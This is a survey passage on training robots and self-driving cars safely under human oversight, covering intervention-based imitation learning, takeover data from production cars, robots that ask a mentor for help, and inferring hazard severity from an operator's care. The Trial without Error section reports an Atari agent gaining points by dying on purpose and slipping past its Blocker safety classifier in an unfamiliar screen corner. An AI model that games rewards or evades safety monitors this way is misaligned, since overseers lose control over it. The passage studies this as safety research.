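Later variants choose who drives by judging risk rather than by a coin toss. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert drives, and only these states go into the new training data.

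Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. A cloned policy drove the test tracks perfectly when the safety network could hand over to the program. The program drove 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy no longer needed the program. But the safety network did not account for braking, so a policy that steered exactly like the expert but failed to brake for a stopped car would have counted as safe.

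A steering error that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore adds a measure of the policy's uncertainty. It trains several networks on the same data, and they tend to agree in familiar states and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The policy keeps control only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and the networks agree with one another.

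The doubt rule assumes that the expert keeps her distance from danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous. On a simulated pendulum, the rule kept the learner near states it had seen, while comparing actions alone let it act in some dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails in bottlenecks, where the expert often has to pass close to danger. If the warehouse robot squeezes past a packing station on every run, the networks will agree there even though a small error could hurt someone.

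In HG-DAgger, the method by Kelly and colleagues, a human driver watches the policy drive, takes over when she considers the situation unsafe, and keeps control until she hands it back. The training data include only her actions while she is in control. Having uninterrupted control gives her normal feedback from the vehicle. Nobody has to define the hazard in advance, because she judges when the situation is unsafe.

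The system also logs the networks' uncertainty at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, policies that started in states with uncertainty below the threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as those that started above it. In tests with a real car among simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger and behaviour cloning had one collision each, but DAgger left the road once and behaviour cloning six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

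*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network to imitate the human's decisions about when to step in, so that the robot can request help itself. The method needed fewer interventions than earlier methods in simulated driving and grid-world tasks, but the experiments did not include real people.

### Late and unnecessary takeovers

A takeover is reliable training data only if it is both timely and necessary. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the first condition, saying that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. But even an attentive supervisor may be unable to meet both conditions at once.

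Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a person at 2 m/s and needs 1 m to stop. If its supervisor takes half a second to react, the robot travels another metre in that time, so she has to decide when it is 2 m away. If the policy would have started braking at 1.5 m, the robot would have stopped safely without her, but she cannot know that at 2 m. Taking over may be unnecessary, but if she waits to see whether the robot brakes, she will be too late if it doesn't.

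Slow drift makes the timing harder still. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who steps in once the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. A large mistake triggers a takeover at once, but small ones can build up for some time first. Compounding error, which DAgger is meant to correct, often starts with small mistakes, so the supervisor in this model can react to it late.

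People's corrections are not always improvements either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots on three manipulation tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by how well the task could go from there. Participants stepped in when a robot was failing or making too little progress, so these figures don't measure how often people err in emergencies, but they do show that a takeover is weak evidence about which individual action was right.

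### Training on takeovers from production cars

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from such imperfect takeovers using production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The driving model uses seven cameras and laser scans to produce 32 possible paths for the next six seconds. The car follows the one with the highest confidence and replans ten times per second. When the driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and after.

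After removing faulty recordings, Ren and colleagues had 11,162 takeover segments. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the problems involved navigation, such as missing a turn, 33.5% involved lane changes, and 22.3% involved avoiding obstacles. Many of these takeovers may therefore have corrected inconveniences rather than dangers.

Copying the recordings directly can teach the wrong timing. Suppose the car is heading towards a pedestrian and the driver brakes three seconds from now. The recorded path for the next six seconds contains three seconds of the car's mistake followed by three seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies it learns to keep going for three seconds before braking. HG-DAgger avoids this by discarding everything before the takeover, but then the data don't show what the car should have done in those three seconds.

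Ren and colleagues create one by moving the correction earlier. Let $p_t(s)$ be the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$. A path with the correction shifted earlier by $\Delta$ is

$$\tau_{t,\Delta}(s) = p_t(s+\Delta) - p_t(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = 0.5,\ 1.0,\ 1.5,\ 2.0,\ 2.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The formula takes the recorded path from $\Delta$ seconds later onwards and moves its start to the car's present position. With the largest $\Delta$, the driver in the example appears to brake after half a second instead of three.

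Some shifted paths are impossible to follow, because Ren and colleagues accept a shifted path if its initial speed is within 5 m/s of the car's and its heading is within 30°, and a car cannot lose 5 m/s instantly. Others leave the road. The shifted paths are therefore only candidates. The full set of 134 candidates also includes the model's 32 plans, three randomly altered versions of each plan, and the recorded path.

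A second network, the scorer, rates every candidate in the context of the scene. Its training rewards high scores for candidates close to the recorded path, but this counts only a tenth as much during the six seconds before a takeover. For those moments, training adds another loss:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{rec}} - \bar s}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded path's score and $\bar s$ is a type of average of the alternatives' scores. The loss falls as the recorded path's score drops relative to the alternatives' scores. Computing it doesn't require knowing which alternative is better, so nobody has to label a takeover as late or unnecessary.

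The method then replaces the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. The replacement can be an earlier correction if the driver took over late, or the model's own plan if she had no need to intervene. In a sample of training batches, the method replaced 34.39% of these targets. Ren and colleagues then retrained the planning part of the driving model on the result, and the car never runs the scorer.

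They tested the models in scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table shows success rates in the 587 valid scenarios. "Post-optimization" adjusts the recorded path using hand-written penalties and constraints.

| Scenario | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Post-optimization | Full method |
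|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 81.63% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 84.21% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 40.82% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 70.90% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55% | 63.83% | 42.55% | 72.34% |
| Overall | 70.87% | 75.30% | 71.89% | 81.60% |

The full method succeeded in 479 scenarios, compared with 442 for direct imitation and 416 for the deployed model. Post-optimization did better when meeting oncoming traffic, but by only one scenario out of 57. Direct imitation made the model worse at handling cut-ins and passing obstacles, as one might expect if it teaches late reactions, but by only five scenarios and one scenario respectively.

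Ren and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that some takeovers are late and others unnecessary, but they did not count how many of each occurred. The 34.39% is not such a count, because it depends on the scorer's errors and on the chosen margin. Their experiments do suggest, indirectly, that some corrections should have started much earlier. The success rate was 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and rose to 81.48% when they added shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds.

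The deployed model also passed 71% of the scenarios without a driver, even though every scenario came from takeover logs. Many of the takeovers may therefore not have been needed to prevent a collision, though drivers may have had other good reasons for some of them, such as a missed turn.

The other road users in these tests repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a driver who made room for the real car will make room again, and nobody reacts if the car brakes earlier. The tests also leave out any hazard that supervisors failed to notice, since it produced no takeover. Even in these limited tests, the full method failed in 108 scenarios, so although it improves the driving model, the car still needs a supervisor.

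### How late is too late

In a simulator, researchers can test whether a takeover could still work. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) does this with an expert program that has access to the exact positions of other road users. When the program predicts a collision, the method simulates full braking for up to the next two seconds. If braking would be enough, the learner stays in control. If not, the method searches for a path up to 3 m to the side that avoids the collision. The expert takes over if such a path exists and the danger is close enough. This is an approximate check of whether the car has entered the backward reachable tube.

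Zhong and colleagues also examined what a standard expert program, which mainly brakes, would have done in the last second before actual collisions. About 45% of its plans still led to a predicted collision. Allowing the expert to swerve reduced this to 31%. An expert's label can therefore be useless even when the expert has perfect information about the scene.

When takeovers were delayed by 0.3 seconds, the rate of collisions with the road user that had triggered the takeover rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the method specified brought no clear benefit. A human who needs half a second to react would take over too late unless she anticipated the danger.

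For the same driving model, the complete method raised the success rate on a standard set of simulated routes from 65% to 73%. It does not directly replace takeovers on real roads, because about 44% of its new training data came from events in which the simulated car crashed. The method attaches better plans to the two seconds before each crash if the other road user was visible to the learner.

### Creating the missing failures

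Takeover logs contain only situations that some car has encountered. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead add hazards to reconstructions of real streets. In their main example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and a program provides the demonstration, in which the car slows down beforehand and then stops. They group the scenarios by how much time the car has before impact, measure how often the model fails in each group, and give the groups with more failures a larger share of the next round's training data.

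After five rounds, two vision-language-action models produced plans that avoided the pedestrian more often. AutoVLA's plans did so at 58% of tested moments, up from 26%, and ReCogDrive's at 77%, up from 39%. But the models mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. Their scores for braking harder once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.09 to 0.12 for AutoVLA and from 0.05 to 0.19 for ReCogDrive.

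Every scenario has a matching version without the pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues removed these versions from the training data, ReCogDrive learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, so its collision-free score rose to 94% but its progress on empty streets fell from 67% to 22%.

Better plans did not always produce safer driving. When AutoVLA controlled the simulated car, it hit the pedestrian in 36% of runs before this training and 75% afterwards. Two further rounds of training, in which the model learned while controlling the car, reduced the collision rate to 12%. The initial increase shows why DAgger collects data from the learner's own runs.

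Luo and colleagues then tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model got past the dummy safely in one of five trials, and the model after the first stage of training did so in four. It was moving at 2.9 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 4.0 m/s for the original, so it had 3.6 seconds instead of 1.9 before reaching the dummy's path. The version that was also trained while controlling the simulated car succeeded in only two, although it had done best in simulation. With five trials each, chance could explain much of these differences.

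## A robot that asks a mentor before it acts

A supervisor can take over in time only if they notice the danger early enough. The robot could instead watch for unfamiliar situations and ask a person what to do before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies mathematically when this prevents catastrophes.

In the model, the robot starts without demonstrations, and nobody resets it after a mistake. In each round, it observes its situation and either chooses an action or queries a *mentor*, who shows it the action she would take. The payoff for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The robot never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The goal is to maximize the product of all the payoffs,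 which is the probability that the robot never causes a catastrophe.

Rare errors lower a product of payoffs far more than they lower the average. A robot with a payoff of 0.999 in every round also averages 0.999, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe is 0.999^1000, or 37%. At ten decisions per second, 1,000 rounds take 100 seconds. For a 99% chance, the robot would need a payoff of about 0.99999 in every round.

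Most theory of online learning, in which a system learns while it acts, only asks that the average loss per round shrink towards zero. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is a good result. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of injuring someone, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter target for the *regret*, the robot's total shortfall compared with the mentor:

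$$R_T = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the payoff in round $t$, $x_t$ is the situation, $y_t$ is the robot's action, and $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the action the mentor would take. A regret of 0.01 means the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% of the mentor's. The total regret and the fraction of rounds in which the robot asks the mentor should both approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

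### Advice that carries over to similar situations

A robot that asks only sometimes has to reuse old advice. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation $x'$ is almost as safe as her own choice would be in a similar situation $x$:

$$\left|\,\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the risk can grow with the distance between the two situations.

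This holds in the aisle only if the mentor is cautious enough. Suppose the robot approaches a stationary person at 2 m/s and makes ten decisions per second. Each decision to drive on brings it 20 cm closer, and it needs 1 m to stop, so driving on when the person is less than 1.2 m away makes a collision unavoidable. If the mentor always brakes from 3 m, a robot that wrongly drives on at 2.9 m because she did so at 3.1 m does no harm. Her caution, which leaves gaps in recorded demonstrations, is therefore an advantage here. But if she drives on until the last possible moment, a robot that does the same even a centimetre closer to the person is certain to collide, and no finite $L$ describes so abrupt a change.

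### When a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization and a mentor who never errs, the robot may need to ask constantly. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of rounds in which the robot asks shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also shrinks to zero.

The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into short sections. There are two actions, and a coin toss for each section decides which one is safe. The wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the risk never jumps and local generalization holds. But the robot can't use advice about one section to tell which action is safe in the next, because each section has its own coin toss.

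With a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the robot never queries the mentor in at least 90% of the sections, and in those it is wrong about half the time. For $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 400,000. The robot takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so it has a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With a billion rounds, a million queries and 32 million sections, that chance falls to 2%.

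In a real aisle, the safe action doesn't change at random every few millimetres. Plaut and colleagues rule out worlds where it does by requiring that the mentor's policy come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever a person is closer than some fixed distance. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it brakes at 3 m but drives on at 2 m. In the coin-toss world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

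A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, meaning that no narrow range of them comes up more often than a fixed multiple of its share of all possible situations. Without smoothness, an adversary could keep choosing distances between the longest at which the mentor has braked and the shortest at which she has driven on, where the robot can only guess. If an adversary may choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

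### How the robot decides when to ask

Under either condition, a fairly simple algorithm achieves both goals:

1. Before it starts, the robot draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates every policy the mentor might follow. All candidates have the same weight.
2. In each round, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and this candidate proposes an action.
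3. In a random selection of rounds, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagrees with her.
4. It searches its memory for the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended the proposed action. If that situation is within a distance $r$, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks her, does what she recommends, and stores the situation with her answer.

The first three steps are a version of Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm. The fourth adds the safety check. If a candidate proposes driving on, only situations in which the mentor drove on count as similar, so a nearly identical situation in which she braked doesn't count.

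The proof bounds the regret by multiplying the number of mistakes by the loss from each. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes to roughly $Tr^n$, leaving out constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Local generalization limits the loss from each mistake to $Lr$, because the mentor recommended the same action in a situation at most a distance $r$ away. The regret is therefore roughly $LTr^{n+1}$. A smaller $r$ reduces the regret but makes the robot ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues set $r = T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, which makes the regret shrink as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ while the number of questions grows only as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

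Showing that the fourth step does not produce too many questions is harder. Only a limited number of stored situations can fit into the space if each is at least $r$ from all the others with the same answer. But the robot may propose driving on when the mentor would brake, and then store a braking situation right next to another one. This happens only when the proposal was wrong, so the limit on mistakes also limits these extra questions.

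If one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, inputs are evenly spread, $L = 1$ and the VC dimension is 1, the bounds with their constants allow at most about 1,400 mistakes in a million rounds. Each mistake lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.0001, so the robot's overall chance is at least 87% of the mentor's. The robot asks roughly 100,000 questions at random and at most about 21,000 because a situation is unfamiliar. Over a billion rounds, the guarantee improves to 98% and the robot asks in about 3% of rounds.

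The guarantee becomes much weaker with more dimensions. Describing a robot's position, speed and load, along with the movements of two people nearby, easily takes ten numbers. With ten dimensions, the random questions alone would take up 72% of a million rounds, and the bound on regret would still be too large to be useful.

The algorithm needs no failure set and no model of the robot's motion, since it learns about hazards only from the mentor's answers. But its safety guarantee is only relative to the mentor's safety. For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds, the mentor's risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, perhaps the application shouldn't be pursued.

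### Actions that close off the future

This guarantee covers catastrophes but not whether the robot delivers any boxes. It also compares the robot with the mentor only in situations the robot has reached. If the robot drives off a loading dock and can't get back up, the mentor couldn't do any better from there, so later rounds add no regret.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), addresses both problems. It compares the total reward that the robot and the mentor earn in separate runs from the same starting point. The paper illustrates the need for a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. A robot that learns only by trial has to guess. Some earlier definitions of regret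 would count the robot as successful even if it ended up in Hell, since no action there is better than any other.

The follow-up splits the robot's shortfall into two parts. One part comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the other from ending up in worse states than she would. The proof limits the second part by using the fact that the robot never sees payoffs. The robot's behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee holds for every definition at once, including those that count entering a particular set of states as a catastrophe.

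A mistake can reduce the reward in every later round, so the total shortfall over $T$ rounds can be about $T$ times the regret for catastrophes. That regret approaches zero as $T$ grows, so the shortfall per round does too. The fraction of rounds in which the robot queries the mentor also approaches zero, even though the robot has no resets and may never see the same state twice.

The follow-up describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm needs exact distances between states and full knowledge of the current state, and with many dimensions the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the robot with recorded data. Demonstrations could be a good source, since they cover ordinary driving and would let the mentor focus on situations they don't cover.

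### Trial without Error

An earlier experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), tried to save the human's time by training a classifier to replace her. A human watched a reinforcement learning agent play Atari video games for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, she blocked the action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play. The researchers set its threshold to let fewer catastrophic actions through, even if that meant blocking more safe ones.

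| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties alone reduced this number but never to zero. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had earned rewards for causing them.

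Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because the corner looked unlike the rest of the game. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. At the remaining rate of one death per 10,000 frames, the agent still has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

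A classifier outputs an answer even in unfamiliar situations, whereas the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues would ask for help if it detected that the corner was unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues themselves suggested calling the human back for novel states.

They also calculated how much human time their method needs. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one in 166 observations was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours. If the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A competent policy therefore increases the human time needed to train the Blocker because it produces fewer catastrophic examples, just as a good operator produces fewer collisions in the data.

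This was early work in simulation, where the human could still prevent a catastrophe at the last moment. That would not be possible with a robot that moves at 2 m/s and needs 1 m to stop. Researchers have since applied the idea of automating the supervisor to physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to step in, how to correct the robot and when to return control. A human can still take over as a backstop.

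### Waiting for the mentor

In the theory, the mentor answers before anything else happens. If the warehouse robot kept moving at 2 m/s for the 0.8 seconds that a decision took in Pong, it would have to ask at least 2.6 m before an obstacle to stop in time. Saunders and colleagues also slowed the game down for the human, and a remote operator who first has to interpret a camera image could take longer.

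The robot could brake while it waits. That works in an aisle, but it relies on someone knowing beforehand that stopping is safe. A drone can't safely stop its motors in flight, and a vehicle that halts on a railway crossing creates a new danger.

The number of questions is a problem even for a quick mentor. At ten decisions per second, the million rounds in the one-dimensional example last 28 hours. Answering 100,000 questions at 0.8 seconds each would take the mentor 22 hours, and with that many answers, some are likely to be wrong. In Road Runner, even researchers overseeing their own experiment made labelling mistakes.

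Asking for help after acting would save time, but it is useful only if someone can repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots to recognize and avoid states they can't leave by themselves, and to request help if they enter one anyway. In their example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and a person can put it back.

If no mentor is available, the robot may be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* analyses a system that in each round either runs an existing policy, whose losses may be unlimited, or abstains and receives a reward of zero. This approach again requires a safe way of doing nothing.

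### Recognizing the unfamiliar in a camera image

The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$, but its measure of how far a situation is from earlier ones has to reflect risk. Comparing camera images pixel by pixel would not work, because a harmless change in lighting can alter every pixel, while a child's hand at the edge of a shelf alters only a few.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several practical substitutes in the video game CoinRun. Their agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right, then played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. It tended to jump over the coin and keep running right. A second agent, trained on the new levels, acted as the mentor.

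Asking for help improved results with every method. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which action to take usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. A detector for unusual images did about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests did not coincide with the coin's appearance either.

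Trinh and colleagues then used the new levels themselves to train policies for when to ask, which would be impossible for unforeseen hazards. A policy given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. One given the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). The researchers suspect that the agent never learned to represent the coin, because running to the right was enough to earn the reward. A robot trained only in empty aisles might likewise have no internal representation of a person, and a similarity measure based on its representations could treat an aisle with a person in it as familiar.

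*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, five of which involved a robot arm with colour and depth images. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The experts were programs that never tired or hesitated, and the score balanced task reward against a fixed penalty for each step of help. A method could score well and still fail to ask for help in the one situation where someone gets hurt.

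## Reading the severity of a fall from an operator's care

When an operator brakes, the robot learns that braking was right, but not whether driving on would have scuffed a box or killed someone. The difference matters whenever avoiding a hazard takes time or money, because the robot has to decide how much of either to use. A good operator often behaves the same way around a mild hazard as around a deadly one, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the operator's rewards from her behaviour, often can't distinguish the two.

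### Why a detour hides the size of the penalty

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive along the edge of a loading dock, with a 5% chance of falling off, or take a detour with a 2-point penalty for lost time. If the penalty for a fall is more than 40 points, the detour is better on average. An operator who thinks the penalty for a fall is 100 points and one who thinks it is 10,000 will both take the detour every time. Their recordings show only that the penalty is above 40 points, and a thousand more recordings of the same detour would show nothing further.

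*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this ambiguity mathematically for the most common models of expert behaviour. It notes that the ambiguity need not matter if the goal is only to imitate someone. In the example, a robot that assumes either penalty takes the detour and stays safe. But suppose a pallet blocks the detour and the robot would lose 50 points by taking the only other safe route. The risk of falling along the edge then loses it 5 points on average if the penalty for a fall is 100, and 500 points if the penalty is 10,000. A robot that assumes the smaller penalty therefore drives along the edge, while one that assumes the larger penalty goes the long way round.

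Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the range. If the operator also accepts a detour that loses 50 points, the penalty for a fall must be at least 1,000. To show that the penalty is as high as 10,000, she would have to accept a detour that loses 500 points, and few warehouses offer such a choice. A robot can handle the remaining ambiguity by planning for the largest penalty that fits the recordings, or it can avoid using penalties by treating the edge as forbidden. Hanslope and Aitchison try to reduce the ambiguity by looking at how the operator moves as well as where she goes.

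### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison start from the observation that people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. An operator might steer the same path past a stack of empty boxes as past a ladder with someone on it, but she will take more care near the ladder.

The idea was tested in a simulated four-by-six grid with a cliff. At every step, the expert chooses a direction and a level of carefulness $c$. The move succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$, which is 50% at level 1, 94% at level 4 and 99.9% at level 10. Each extra level halves the chance of failure but adds the same penalty, so more care is worthwhile where a failure would be worse.

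When a computer calculated the expert's behaviour, Hanslope and Aitchison inferred the rewards with a linear programme, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. IRL fits this form because the expected total reward of a fixed policy is linear in the unknown rewards. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_E$ be the same quantity for the expert. If the expert is optimal, then for every alternative policy $\pi$

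$$\sum_{s,a} \big[\mu_E(s,a) - \mu_\pi(s,a)\big]\,R(s,a) \;\ge\; 0$$

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or setting them all to zero, still satisfies these constraints, so they don't determine the scale of the rewards. Hanslope and Aitchison fix the scale by setting a maximum reward of 1,000 in advance.

People seldom choose exactly the best level of care, so strict constraints could rule out every sensible reward. For human play, the researchers instead minimized a loss, which measures how badly a candidate set of rewards explains what the player did.

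Without the carefulness signal, the method underestimated the penalty for falling even with 10,000 runs. With it, the method captured how severe the fall was from 100 runs by the computed expert, and also from 10 runs by a human. The result is good evidence that care separates mild falls from severe ones, but we can't tell how precisely, because Hanslope and Aitchison plot the inferred rewards without stating exact penalties.

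### How much one level of care reveals

A simplified calculation, which is not from their paper, gives an idea of the precision. Consider a single move beside the cliff, where each level of care costs 1 point. Assume that a failed move goes in one of four directions at random, and that one of them leads over the edge. The chance of a fall is then $2^{-c}/4$, and if a fall costs $D$ points, the expected cost of the move is

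$$c + \frac{D \cdot 2^{-c}}{4}$$

Going from level $c-1$ to level $c$ loses 1 point and saves $D \cdot 2^{-c}/4$, so it is worthwhile if $D$ is at least $2^{c+2}$. At the best level $c$, $D$ therefore lies between $2^{c+2}$ and $2^{c+3}$.

| Cost of a fall | Best level of care | Remaining chance of a fall | Costs that fit this level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 64 to 128 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 512 | 512 to 1,024 |
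| 10,000 | 11 | 1 in 8,192 | 8,192 to 16,384 |

The two operators who took the same detour now differ by seven levels. A single observed level of care gives the severity of a fall to within a factor of two. Misreading it by one level changes the estimate by another factor of two, which still leaves it accurate enough to distinguish a nuisance from a catastrophe.

The expert is likely to be off by one level, though, because such an error loses very few points. If a fall loses 1,000 points, the expected loss is 8.95 points at level 7 and 8.98 at level 8. For any fall penalty, at least one of the two levels next to the best is no more than a third of a point worse. Random errors like these average out over many moves.

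Consistent errors bias the robot's estimate of how severe a fall is. If an operator is in a hurry and counts each level of care as a loss of 4 points instead of 1, she chooses two levels fewer, and a robot that doesn't know about her hurry underestimates the severity by a factor of four. If she thinks that moves fail eight times as often as they do, she chooses three levels more. Her choice depends only on the severity of the fall multiplied by its perceived probability and divided by the points she counts against each level of care, so the robot has to know two of these to work out the third.

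The experiment made it easy to infer a fall's severity from the player's care, because the player set care with an explicit dial and the success probability at each setting followed a simple formula. The only human player was one of the authors, who knew what the dial was for. Carefulness also had a cap of 14 levels. If level 14 is the highest, every fall with a penalty above 65,536 points leads to the same choice in the one-step calculation, so an injury and a death could look alike. The maximum reward was also preset, so the scale of the inferred penalties comes partly from the designer.

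### Experts who give extra weight to the worst case

The calculation also assumes that the expert minimizes her average cost. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites extensive evidence that people often don't. One alternative is that they minimize the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x.

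Suppose the expert beside the cliff considers only the worst 10% of cases. At any sensible level of care, far fewer than 10% of cases are falls, so the worst 10% include all of them, and falls are ten times as frequent there as overall. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000 points, she acts as if it were 10,000 and chooses level 11 instead of level 7. A robot that assumes she minimizes the average over all cases will overestimate the severity about tenfold and be too cautious. If it makes the same assumption about an operator who ignores unlikely events, it will underestimate the severity, which is more dangerous.

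Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, try to infer the expert's attitude to risk together with her costs. In their model, she evaluates an uncertain cost $Z$ as

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$$

where $P$ is a set of probability distributions. She acts as if the least favourable distribution in the set were the true one. If $P$ contains only the true distribution, she minimizes the average, and if it contains all distributions, she considers only the worst case. CVaR lies in between. The algorithm starts with all distributions and uses each demonstration to rule some out.

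Ten people played a driving game in which they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car picked one of five manoeuvres at random, with a 2.5% chance of slowing down sharply. Each person's training data covered one minute, or 30 manoeuvres, so there was a 47% chance that it contained no sharp slowdown. The most cautious player dropped back before each new manoeuvre anyway. One advantage of reading caution from demonstrations is that it can appear even in data that doesn't include the dangerous event.

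Majumdar and colleagues use timing to separate a player's costs from their attitude to risk. Once a manoeuvre has begun, the player knows what the other car will do for the next two seconds, so the player's reactions reflect only their costs. Their preparations before the manoeuvre reflect their attitude to risk. The resulting model predicted the following distance more accurately than an average-cost model for eight of the ten players, by up to about 30%. For one player the error was twice as large, because the algorithm had ruled out almost no distributions and treated that player as an extreme pessimist.

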